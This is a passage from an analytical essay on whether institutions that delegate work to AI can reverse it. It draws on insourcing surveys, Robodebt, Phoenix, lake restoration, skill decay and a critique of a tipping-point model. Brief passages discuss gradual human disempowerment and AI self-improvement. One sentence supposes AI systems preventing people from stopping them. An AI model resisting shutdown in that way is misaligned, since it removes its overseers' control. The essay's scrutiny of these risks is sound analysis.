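The argument holds even without hysteresis. If AI remains cheaper and better than human labour, institutions may never go back because the driver never falls. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress reversed or AI became much more expensive, it would matter a great deal whether institutions had kept the means to return to human labour.

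In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power, because people would still own the capital that AI makes productive and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. He adds that the leaders of states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson thinks the more convincing versions of the argument end with a small group of people holding most of the power, or depend on AI systems that do not do what their users want. He also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response.

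He suggests there may be two basins of attraction. AI systems reliable enough to help make their successors more reliable would keep improving, while less reliable ones would make little progress. This too is a conjecture, but it illustrates how reinforcing feedbacks could favour human control as well as weaken it.

Davidson's objection is strongest against the claim that all humans would be disempowered. It is less reassuring for people outside the small group, who might be just as unable to reverse the change. Formal authority can also outlast real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes, though the King has no say in how the government spends them. However, British monarchs lost their power through a civil war and a revolution as well as gradual change, so they are an imperfect example of losing power unnoticed. A gradual process gives people time to respond,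 but that time is useful only if they keep the staff, records and authority they need to act.

### Local governments that took services back

Governments delegated work long before AI, usually to private contractors, and they have often taken it back. Warner and Hefetz (2012), in *Insourcing and outsourcing*, studied surveys of American local governments covering 67 services, such as waste collection and street repair. They found that between 2002 and 2007, governments brought services back in-house about as often as they contracted new ones out.

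In a 2012 survey, ICMA's *Profile of Local Government Service Delivery Choices*, 18% of local governments said that they had taken back at least one service in the previous five years. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for taking a service back | Share of governments |
|---|---|
| Savings were too small | 53% |
| Quality was unsatisfactory | 51% |
| The government's own efficiency had improved | 30% |
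| In-house staff made a successful proposal | 23% |
| Political support for bringing it back was strong | 15% |
| Monitoring the contract was difficult | 13% |

The 18% is the share of governments that took back at least one service, not the share of contracts reversed, so a city that took back one service out of 20 counts the same as one that took back all of them. Only 21% of the governments that ICMA contacted replied.

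These figures are good evidence that delegation is not generally one-way, but they do not rule out hysteresis. A city might contract out its waste collection to save 5% but take it back only when the contractor costs 20% more than its own staff would. The survey would record both decisions without showing the gap between the cost thresholds that prompted them.

Taking services back was also easier because cities could hire waste collectors and road crews from the contractor or a neighbouring town. Many governments had never handed over all the work. In the ICMA survey, 48% of the governments that reported how they repaired streets used their own employees for part of the work. Warner and Hefetz conclude that such mixed arrangements preserve a government's ability to provide a service if a contract fails.

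### When the experts have left

Taking work back is harder when a government has lost specialised staff. ITPro's *Government, outsourcing and the £3,500 PC* reports that successive outsourcing contracts reduced British departments' expertise in running their own computer systems. By 2016 the government wanted to bring the work back, but the chief executive of the civil service said that it needed thousands of technical staff and blamed a shortage of skills for many failed projects, according to The Register's *Government in-sourcing* (2016). The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes a project on which four contractors held all the technical knowledge, so losing them would have delayed it by months, if not years. In both cases the expertise could be replaced, though with difficulty.

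Canada's federal payroll is a more serious case, though it involved conventional software rather than AI. The government wanted to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2017) reported that by early 2016 the government had cut about 1,200 pay adviser posts in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a single centre. The new system, Phoenix, then paid thousands of people late or incorrectly. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance estimated unplanned costs of about C$2.2 billion for a project that was meant to save C$70 million a year.

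The government has kept using Phoenix for years after it failed, while preparing to move to another product, Dayforce, rather than back to the old system. It first planned to have Dayforce in place by 2034 and now wants it sooner, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce*. Lethbridge News Now reports that the government spent C$280 million on the replacement between 2018 and 2023 and budgeted another C$566 million into 2027.

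The loss of pay advisers may have contributed, as may the age of the old software, but nobody has separated their effects. Another 55 departments and agencies kept about 800 advisers and went on entering their own pay data in the new system. If they corrected errors much faster than the 46 that had lost their advisers, that would be evidence that the retained staff mattered.

### Automated systems that governments withdrew

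Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused, cancelled or banned. Eighteen of these were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and 12 ended during development or testing. The other 31 had already been in use, some of them for years:

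| System | Task | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Automatic findings of unemployment benefit fraud | 2013–2015 |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Identifying children at risk | 2015–2017 |
| HART, Durham (England) | Assessing the risk of reoffending | 2016–2020 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | 2014–2020 |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Predicting where crimes would occur | 2009–2020 |

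Officials' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to half of the 61 decisions. Pressure from outside the agency was often important once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems withdrawn after use began, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had received critical or investigative media coverage.

Australia's Robodebt, which ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019, shows that taking back decisions can involve much more than switching a system off. It calculated people's average fortnightly income from tax records and applied that average to the fortnights for which they had received welfare payments. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and correctly claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden income while on benefits. The system then issued demands for money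 that people did not owe. Robodebt affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent.

The scheme ended in 2019, when a court ruled it illegal. Undoing the harm has taken much longer. The government settled a class action in 2020, but Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the claimants had lacked important evidence that emerged only in a later public inquiry. They appealed in 2024. Services Australia reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and that the lawyers handling the claims expect to begin paying those that need individual assessment in mid-2028. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

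Even so, Robodebt was a fairly easy system to stop. It automated one step, the calculation of debts, in an agency that still employed thousands of people to handle welfare claims. The judges who could rule against it had not handed their own work to a machine. But in the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the bodies that might order a reversal also depend on AI.

### Companies and AI agents

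Companies have also reversed such decisions. Klarna resumed recruiting customer-service agents. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies after introducing an AI voice bot, then cancelled them weeks later, in August 2025, and admitted that it still needed the jobs. Both companies could find people to do the work, and the bank had hardly begun to lose its staff.

AI agents can take over longer sequences of work than these earlier tools. The benefits company WTW uses them to send employees' choices to 160 outside vendors, saving tens of thousands of staff hours, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026). In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave all its staff access to agents for multi-step tasks such as reviewing applications, but made their use optional.

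Requiring human approval keeps legal authority with people, but it may not preserve their ability to do the work. Someone who approves 200 cases a day learns little about how to prepare one. Making the AI tool optional leaves more room for practice, if many staff still choose to work without it.

### What would settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that delegating work to AI does not generally lock institutions in, since they often take the work back when a failure is visible and people can still do it. But most of the systems they withdrew were narrow, and many were recent. These reversals are therefore weak evidence of whether an agency could take work back after using AI for most of it for 20 years.

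A count of withdrawn systems cannot show how often institutions take decisions back, because nobody knows how many systems were running. The 31 withdrawn systems that Redden and colleagues found would be 31% of 100 systems but about 0.3% of 10,000. Finding the rate would require public registers that list every system, when it started, what it decides, how many people can still do the work, and, if it ended, when and why.

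Even with such registers, a falling rate of withdrawal would be ambiguous. Agencies tend to drop bad systems early, so older systems may survive because they are better, not because agencies can't give them up. A fairer comparison would use withdrawals unrelated to how well the system worked, such as those caused by a supplier's bankruptcy. Researchers could measure how long each agency took to regain its earlier speed and accuracy in deciding cases. If agencies that had delegated for ten years recovered about as fast as those that had delegated for one, lock-in would be a minor problem. The case for hysteresis would be much stronger if recovery took much longer once experienced staff had left, or if agencies went back to AI as soon as they could even though it was no better or cheaper than when they first adopted it.

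Without waiting for a bankruptcy, agencies could measure their capacity to decide cases without AI by giving staff a random sample to decide unaided each month and recording the time taken and the error rate. The sample should include difficult cases, since an agency may still handle routine claims competently after its last expert in the unusual ones has retired. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly suggests long-term studies that might detect a loss of human control before its worst effects.

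## Preventing a shift and reversing one

An agency that finds its staff's unaided ability slipping has several options if the system has two stable states. The cubic equation dx/dt = a + kx − x³ makes them easy to compare.

Before a shift, the simplest option is to keep the driver, a, below the fold at 0.385. Suppose instead that the system, with k = 1, has already jumped to the upper state, and the driver has since come back to −0.1. The state variable, x, is still at 0.95, and the boundary between the basins is at 0.10. Managers can lower the driver further, past the threshold of return at −0.385, push x below 0.10 without changing the driver, or weaken the feedback, k. If k falls from 1 to 0.4, the threshold of return rises to about −0.097, so the upper state no longer exists at a = −0.1 and x slowly returns to the lower state by itself. Any of these measures can be temporary, because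 once x is in the lower state, it stays there as long as a remains below 0.385.

Weakening the feedback in advance makes the first shift easier to trigger. With k = 0.4, the shift happens once a passes 0.097 instead of 0.385, although the jump is over a third smaller. Measures that only help recovery, such as replanting a lake or retraining staff, can raise the threshold of return without making the first shift any easier.

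### How long restored lakes stayed clear

The Netherlands has been cutting the flow of nutrients into its lakes since 1980. Ibelings and colleagues report that phosphorus and algae fell substantially in most Dutch lakes, but the water in many of them did not become clearer. Managers therefore began removing fish as well.

In Lake Veluwe, fishing crews reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Stoneworts then spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter algae out of the water, returned in large numbers. The fishing lasted about five years, so it was more like sustained pressure than a single push. Ibelings and colleagues can't be sure the lake would have stayed partly murky without the fishing, but they think the bream would have kept stoneworts out of the deepest parts.

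The recovered lake can probably tolerate more phosphorus than it could while recovering. The stoneworts came back only when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre, but Ibelings and colleagues cite an estimate that the water should stay clear at 0.10 to 0.15 if managers look after the plants, mussels and fish.

Most lakes have done less well. *Lake restoration* covers more than 70 projects, mainly in Denmark and the Netherlands. In over half of those that removed fish, the water became clearer and algae at least halved within a few years. Long-term records exist for only a few lakes, but most of these were murky again within ten years. *Lake restoration studies*, a review of north-western Europe, concludes that failures probably outnumber successes over a decade, partly because managers had not reduced phosphorus enough.

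That explanation fits the theory, since a push works only if the lake has a stable clear-water state to settle into. But a relapse could also mean that the lake never had two stable states. In *What is the influence of a reduction of planktivorous and benthivorous fish*, Bernes, Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that removing fish works better when managers remove more of them, and tends to work particularly well in small lakes with high phosphorus. The simple model would predict failure at high phosphorus. Perhaps these lakes had more algae to lose, and the improvement was temporary. Successes and failures occurred under a wide range of conditions, so managers can't rely on the theory to predict which lakes will stay clear.

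### Keeping skills and relearning them

The models of AI adoption suggest similar measures, though nobody has tested them on a real profession. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, tools or work rules that keep people practising would weaken the feedback. In their main example, the second stable state disappears if AI users keep at least 47% of full skill.

AI users have to keep more of their skill if AI output becomes more varied, because variety weakens the crowding that holds adoption back. If the crowding cost falls from 0.25 to 0.10, they have to keep about 77% of full skill. Frigerio and colleagues do not recommend making AI output less varied, because variety has benefits that the model leaves out.

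Practice also takes time. Suppose AI halves the time a task takes, and an employer has staff do one task in ten without it. The time saved falls from 50% to 45%. That is a modest loss if the practice maintains the skill, but nobody knows whether doing one task in ten unaided would preserve 47% of a skill or 10%.

The employer must also decide who practises working without AI. In the model, the gap in skill between people working with and without AI is ρ/(1 + ρ) of the full range, where ρ is again the speed of skill change relative to switching. If people rarely switch and ρ is 3, there is only one stable state, but the gap is 75%. If they switch often and ρ is 0.3, the gap is 23%, but there can be two stable states. A hospital that always had the same doctors work without AI would therefore protect a core of experts while the others lost their skills. Rotating all the doctors would keep everyone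 moderately skilled, but with more risk that the whole hospital came to depend on AI.

Lambiotte emphasises relearning because the threshold of return depends on how fast people relearn skills, not on how fast they lose them. Lambiotte therefore expects that training people who go back to unaided work will make a return easier, while tools that keep users engaged will only delay the shift.

Frigerio and colleagues are more hopeful about such tools because they assume that engaged users keep some skill permanently, whereas in Lambiotte's model skill eventually falls to zero. The rough calculation that puts Lambiotte's threshold at 0.29 would put it at 0.50 if people began relearning with 30% of their skill, and at 0.44 if they began with none but relearned twice as fast. A short trial cannot distinguish a tool that stops the loss of skill partway from one that only slows it, so researchers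 would have to test unaided skill repeatedly until it levelled off.

A subsidy could push people back to unaided work. People in Lambiotte's model respond only to differences in payoffs, so paying everyone who works without AI an extra 0.3 has the same effect as reducing AI's payoff by 0.3. If AI is worth 0.6, the subsidy effectively lowers its payoff to 0.3, just below the 0.32 threshold for return in the main example. Unaided work could then spread, and would continue after the subsidy ended. The population would gain from returning, because a fully skilled person earns 1 in this model. Where AI is worth more than expert work, the subsidy would have to be permanent, and it would pay people to do worse work. The only good reason for it would then be insurance against losing the AI.

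### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) propose a more drastic policy for shared knowledge. A regulator would first block all AI recommendations, so that people had to learn for themselves, and later allow them again with a permanent limit on their accuracy. In the model, the regulator enforces this limit by adding random errors to the recommendations.

The moratorium works by lowering the boundary above which knowledge recovers. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 5, the boundary is 0.36 at an AI accuracy of 0.19, so knowledge of 0.2 would keep falling. Without AI the boundary is 0.03, so knowledge would recover. Once it rose above 0.36, the regulator could allow AI again at the same accuracy without restarting the decline. A community whose knowledge is still above that level doesn't need the moratorium.

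Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this policy gives the best long-run average welfare among policies that eventually settle on a fixed limit. But a long-run average ignores the transition, so a one-year moratorium and a fifty-year one would count as equally good, even though the second would leave patients without useful advice for much longer. Under the limit, the regulator would also be deliberately making advice worse for people who need it now, and those people could turn to an unrestricted model from abroad.

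The best limit on accuracy is below the point at which knowledge collapses, but not necessarily far below. As communities grow very large, the ratio of the best limit to the collapse point approaches 1/α, where α describes how quickly the cost of effort rises. An elasticity of 5 corresponds to α = 1.2, so the best limit would be about 83% of the collapse point. A regulator who overestimated the collapse point by more than a fifth would then set the limit high enough to cause a collapse.

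Kallel and El Louadi consider the proposal politically infeasible and would rather strengthen the pooling of validated human knowledge. This seems the better place to start because, in the model, better pooling always raises welfare at the high-knowledge state, which makes it worthwhile even without a risk of collapse. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of such pooling. The remaining difficulty is persuading people to contribute when most of the benefit goes to others.

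### Required practice in aviation and medicine

Aviation has the most experience preserving skills that automation has made less necessary. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, but in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals manually.

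There is some evidence that practice helps. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The airlines had not assigned pilots to routes at random, so other differences may have contributed. Pilots in Casner and Schooler's study had more trouble with navigation and planning than with hand-flying, which is a reason to practise those skills too.

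In 2019 Robert Anderson and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which hospital staff practised cardiopulmonary resuscitation at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 15% of those who practised once a year. This skill has little to do with AI. Also, only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, and they may have been unusually diligent. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that annual practice is too infrequent for a skill people rarely use.

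There is less evidence for broad examinations. Doctors certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine before 1990 keep their certificates for life, while those certified later have to renew them. In 2014 Bradley Gray and colleagues compared doctors certified just before and just after the change. They found that the requirement made no detectable difference to avoidable hospital admissions, although the cost of care grew slightly more slowly. A check on how AI affects doctors' skills would need to be more specific, such as measuring how often each doctor finds growths in colonoscopies done without AI.

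### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Some of these measures need many people or firms to cooperate. A company that trains juniors bears the cost, but its competitors may hire them afterwards. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that the threat of a tipping point would persuade companies to do their share, but only if they knew quite precisely where that point was.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, every member lost an average of €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount. When they knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, even though half of the groups did not know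 exactly how large it would be. When the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% risk and also lost. Players in these 20 groups pledged about 16 chips each but bought about eight.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested narrower ranges, again with ten groups for each.

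| Chips needed | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 |
| 145–155 | 4 |
| 140–160 | 0 |
| 135–165 | 0 |
| 100–200 | 0 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The incentives explain why cooperation broke down so suddenly. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it reduces the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The chip's value equals its cost at a width of about 15.8 chips.

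Later results are less bleak. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a repeated game in groups of five. When the threshold required half of the players' money on average, uncertainty about its level did not significantly reduce contributions, but it did when the threshold required three-quarters. Groups that learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought contributed more from then on, but often not enough to make up for the slow start. The paper also cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

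No one has located a threshold for AI to within a factor of two, and there may not be one. A policy that asks firms to keep AI use below some critical share is therefore likely to fail, either because the figure is wrong or because each firm hopes the others will hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that give everyone a reason to comply wherever the threshold lies, such as those backed by trade restrictions, which helped protect the ozone layer. A licensing body could require every member to do the same practice without AI, so that no firm gained by skipping it. A firm that bears the loss itself, such as a hospital whose surgeons lose a skill, has a reason to act without any agreement.

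### Keeping the ability to return

Ibelings and colleagues argue that lake managers may not need proof of alternative stable states, because ignoring the possibility of a sudden shift has done harm. A similar argument supports keeping the ability to work without AI, even if every lost skill would eventually come back. A supplier can fail, raise its prices or withdraw a model, and people who need a year to relearn their work will do it badly in the meantime.

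Practice is worthwhile only up to a point. Suppose an agency loses its AI once every ten years, and then loses half a year's output while staff relearn the work. Spending 5% of staff time on unaided practice would use up half a year's output per decade, so the agency would break even only if the practice prevented the whole loss. Spending 1% would be worthwhile if it prevented more than a fifth of the loss. If there is a second stable state, staff may not relearn the work on their own, and more practice would be justified. An emergency department should probably also practise more, since its mistakes can kill patients, while an office that uses AI to format references need not practise at all.

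## Claims that AI has passed or will pass a tipping point

Several people have said that the world has passed a tipping point for AI, although nobody has located a threshold. Some mean only that something is growing fast, while others mean that the change cannot be reversed. Climate researchers have argued about the same ambiguity for years.

### The dispute among climate researchers

In 2023 the social scientist Manjana Milkoreit warned in *Social tipping points everywhere?* that researchers were overusing the term "social tipping point". In an interview with Bloemink (2025), published in *Social tipping points waiting for the big push*, she said she sees very limited evidence that social tipping points exist, and no clear example of a norm that has tipped.

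In the same article Timothy Lenton, who helped bring the term into climate science, gives electric cars in Norway as an example. More sales led to lower prices and more charging stations, which led to more sales. Milkoreit objects that people still drive cars on the same roads, so it is unclear whether the system has really changed. The two seem to have different state variables in mind. The share of new cars that are electric could have tipped even if the amount of driving has not.

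Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, extend the criticism to physical systems. They object that the term now covers ocean currents, energy prices and food waste, and want researchers to specify separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. They also doubt that the term spurs people to act. In an experiment they cite, people held similar beliefs about how controllable climate change is whether they had read about tipping points or gradual warming. Many people also mistake the 1.5°C target for a tipping point. Kopp told Grist that scientists could lose credibility if the world passes 1.5°C and nothing obvious happens.

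Lenton replied, also in Grist, that tipping points are real and well established in climate and society, and that in his experience the term helps people understand the risks. *‘Tipping points’ can be positive too* (Smith, Zimm and Lenton, 2023) uses the term to call for setting off rapid changes for the better. It can be right to warn of an unproven danger, which justifies talking about a possible tipping point but not announcing that the world has passed one.

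The two sides have since moved closer. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), which Lenton and Milkoreit both co-wrote, reserves the term "tipping point" for changes with self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. The spread of smartphones doesn't meet that standard, because it had feedbacks and lock-in but no sharp threshold.

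Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, use a looser definition that allows reversible changes, as long as a self-amplifying feedback drives a lasting departure from the system's earlier, roughly proportional response. Under this definition, AI could tip a system even if people could still reverse the change. They also recall catastrophe theory, a mathematical theory of sudden change that researchers in the 1970s applied to fields ranging from biology to linguistics. It fell out of favour, arguably because many of those applications were loose and hard to test.

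### A threshold at 0.85

Most claims about AI are too vague to check against either definition. Park, Kim and Han (2026) make an unusually precise one in *The enrichment paradox*. They argue that people's own skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, that this skill then hardly ever recovers, and that GPT-4 reached this level in March 2023.

Their model has two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is unaided skill, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

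dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves, at a rate set by α, and forget when they delegate, at a rate set by β. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. In the second equation, the driver is K, the AI's ability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term is social pressure, of strength δ, from others who delegate.

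When people have full skill and delegate nothing, a small amount of delegation changes at the rate γ(K − 1). This rate is negative for every K below 1, so full skill is still stable at K = 0.85. It stops being stable only when K reaches 1, the point at which the AI matches a full expert.

The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people, with random variation. They start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. Park and colleagues ran it for 200 time steps at each of 50 values of K and looked for the value at which final skill fell most steeply.

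| AI ability (K) | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise, which pushes people over the boundary between two basins of attraction, but the starting point matters too. With their baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K at 0.85, the two equations lead the same starting population to full dependence even without noise. A population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks keeps its skill, even at K = 0.9. The threshold of 0.85 would therefore move if the simulation began with more skilled people, so it is not a fold bifurcation.

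Full delegation with no skill is also a stable state, whatever the value of K. Small departures from full delegation shrink at the rate γK + δ, which is positive even when K is zero. In this model, people who had delegated everything would keep delegating to an AI that could do nothing, because everyone else did. There is therefore no threshold of AI ability, K, below which their skill would return. This happens because Park and colleagues made the social pressure depend on how many people delegate, not on whether delegating works.

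### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They base this on the factor (H + ε) in the first equation, which makes learning very slow for people with almost no skill. This factor is an assumption. Without it, people who stopped using AI would go from no skill to half of full skill in 14 time units instead of about 92.

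Even so, at the baseline rates, the equation implies that a loss that took a decade would take about 11 years to reverse, not centuries. People who delegate everything lose 99% of their skill in about 154 time units, and people who then work without AI regain 99% of full skill in about 168. The paper's supplement puts the time to regain half of full skill at about 2,000 units, but this estimate doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. The main text gives a recovery time of only 78 units. The equation also omits that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

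### School scores, pilots and doctors

The main evidence is a fit to the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries, from the international PISA tests between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues used each country's level of internet use in place of delegation, so they fitted only the first equation. The fit can't test whether there are two stable states because it leaves out the second equation, in which people with less skill choose to delegate more. All the tests also took place before ChatGPT was released. The average score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and by another 17 in the next four years, which included the pandemic.

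The model explains 95% of the variation in scores with three parameters, but much of that variation is the lasting difference between high-scoring and low-scoring countries. The equation also needs a starting level for each country, which the three parameters don't include. Park and colleagues compare models by their BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, with lower values being better. Their model has a BIC of 521, compared with 541 and 547 for two simpler kinds of curve. If they took the 15 starting levels from the data, counting them as parameters would raise the model's BIC to about 590 and put it last.

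Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting for each of four skills from a single decline over a single period. A rate chosen this way will always reproduce the decline, so the match is not evidence for the model, though they find it encouraging that one structure can describe all four. The declines themselves are also doubtful. The students in the Turkish school trial were learning mathematics, not forgetting it, and the Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues converted a correlation between use and memory into a 30% loss of skill.

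For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill, but these are very different. Suppose pilots' scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and 2% of them fail. If every pilot's score dropped by about nine points, 38% would fail, although the average score would fall by only 11%.

None of this evidence tracks recovery after a decline. Park and colleagues say students who used a tutoring version of the chatbot "recovered fully", but those students were a separate group that had not declined.

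### What the model predicts now

To measure K, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score by an expert's on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, cap each ratio at 1, and average the ratios. GPT-4 gets 0.86, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. Using a lower published estimate of GPT-4's law exam score reduces its average to 0.83, just below the threshold. The scale is also a poor guide to whether people would delegate. A program that guessed at random on the general-knowledge test, which has four options per question, would get a ratio of 0.28, but nobody would delegate work to it.

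If current AI models match experts on all four tests, K is 1 and full skill is no longer a stable state. The model then predicts that people in these fields will eventually delegate everything and lose nearly all their unaided skill. The timing is much less clear, because the simulation has no fixed unit of time. The simulation's 200 steps last about six years if skill fades as fast as Park and colleagues estimate for colonoscopy, and 250 years at their rate for pilots.

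GPT-4 matched experts on the medical test in March 2023. If the simulation is taken to start then, doctors should have almost no unaided skill left by around the end of 2028. The Polish colonoscopy study found a fall of about a fifth. Testing experienced doctors in 2029 could refute the medical version of the claim, provided they had been free to delegate as much as they liked, but nobody alive today could test the version for pilots.

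Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model, not an established fact. That caveat is easy to miss beside a table that puts named AI models above the threshold.

### Fast adoption

In June 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures announced that "AI's consumer tipping point has arrived". It had found that 61% of American adults had used AI in the previous six months, and that nearly one in five used it every day.

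The state variable is the share of adults who use AI. These figures don't include a driver, such as price or usefulness, or a measure of feedback. They also can't show a return path, because they cover a period in which use was rising. Nothing special need happen to adoption at 50% or 61%. The claim is true if it means that AI has become popular, but the survey provides no evidence either way on whether people would keep using AI after it became worse or more expensive.

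### Sudden new abilities

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that AI coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December 2025, causing a "phase shift" in software engineering. Here the state variable is how much programming an agent can do by itself, and the driver is the quality of the underlying model.

An AI ability can appear suddenly without any self-reinforcing feedback. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 8% of such tasks. At 99% it completes 61%, and at 99.9% it completes 95%. A programmer would notice a dramatic change, but the response is steep and reversible, because going back to the older model would lower the completion rate along the same curve. Programmers' habits and skills might not go back so easily, but they are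 a different state variable, and claims that they have tipped need their own evidence.

Researchers had already argued about such jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance often improved smoothly. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their training had reached a certain point, even with smoother scoring.

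The choice of measure probably explains many of the jumps, though not all. All-or-nothing scoring can be the right choice, since a program with one broken step may be useless. Neither side's results show whether there is hysteresis, because ability can jump as model size increases without a second stable state.

### Self-improvement as a point of no return

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Altman's argument includes a real feedback, in which AI helps researchers build better AI. The state variable could be the ability of the best AI systems, and the driver could be the computing power and money that go into research.

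These claims leave out the strength of the feedback. Progress in AI would sustain itself only if each unit of progress led to at least one more, just as job losses that reduce spending would sustain themselves only if each lost job led to at least one more. Scarce chips and increasingly difficult research problems could keep the number below one, while AI that does more of the research could push it above one.

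Even a figure above one would establish only runaway growth, not a point of no return. To test whether the change is reversible, a company could stop using AI in part of its research and see whether progress there slowed to its earlier speed. If it did, people could still slow the process down, although they would keep the knowledge they had already gained. If AI systems could prevent people from stopping them, that would be a much better reason to speak of a point of no return, but that claim needs its own evidence.

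### Permanent harm without a threshold

Neither Altman's claim nor the two stable states in the model by Park and colleagues have been demonstrated, though that doesn't make them false. Some of Park and colleagues' other statements are wrong by their own numbers, such as the claim that recovery would take centuries. They also write that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve the majority of human capability, but in their simulation this leaves people with a skill of only 0.31. Correcting these errors doesn't settle whether a second stable state exists.

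Harm can also be permanent without hysteresis. Abrams and colleagues count the extinction of a species as effectively irreversible, which would be true even if the population had declined in exact proportion to hunting. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also be permanent, whether or not AI development had a tipping point.

The same is true on a smaller scale. Suppose that each percentage-point fall in doctors' detection of growths causes one more cancer death a year. Deaths would rise in proportion to the fall, with no threshold. The doctors might recover their skill after a few months of practice, but the deaths could not be reversed.
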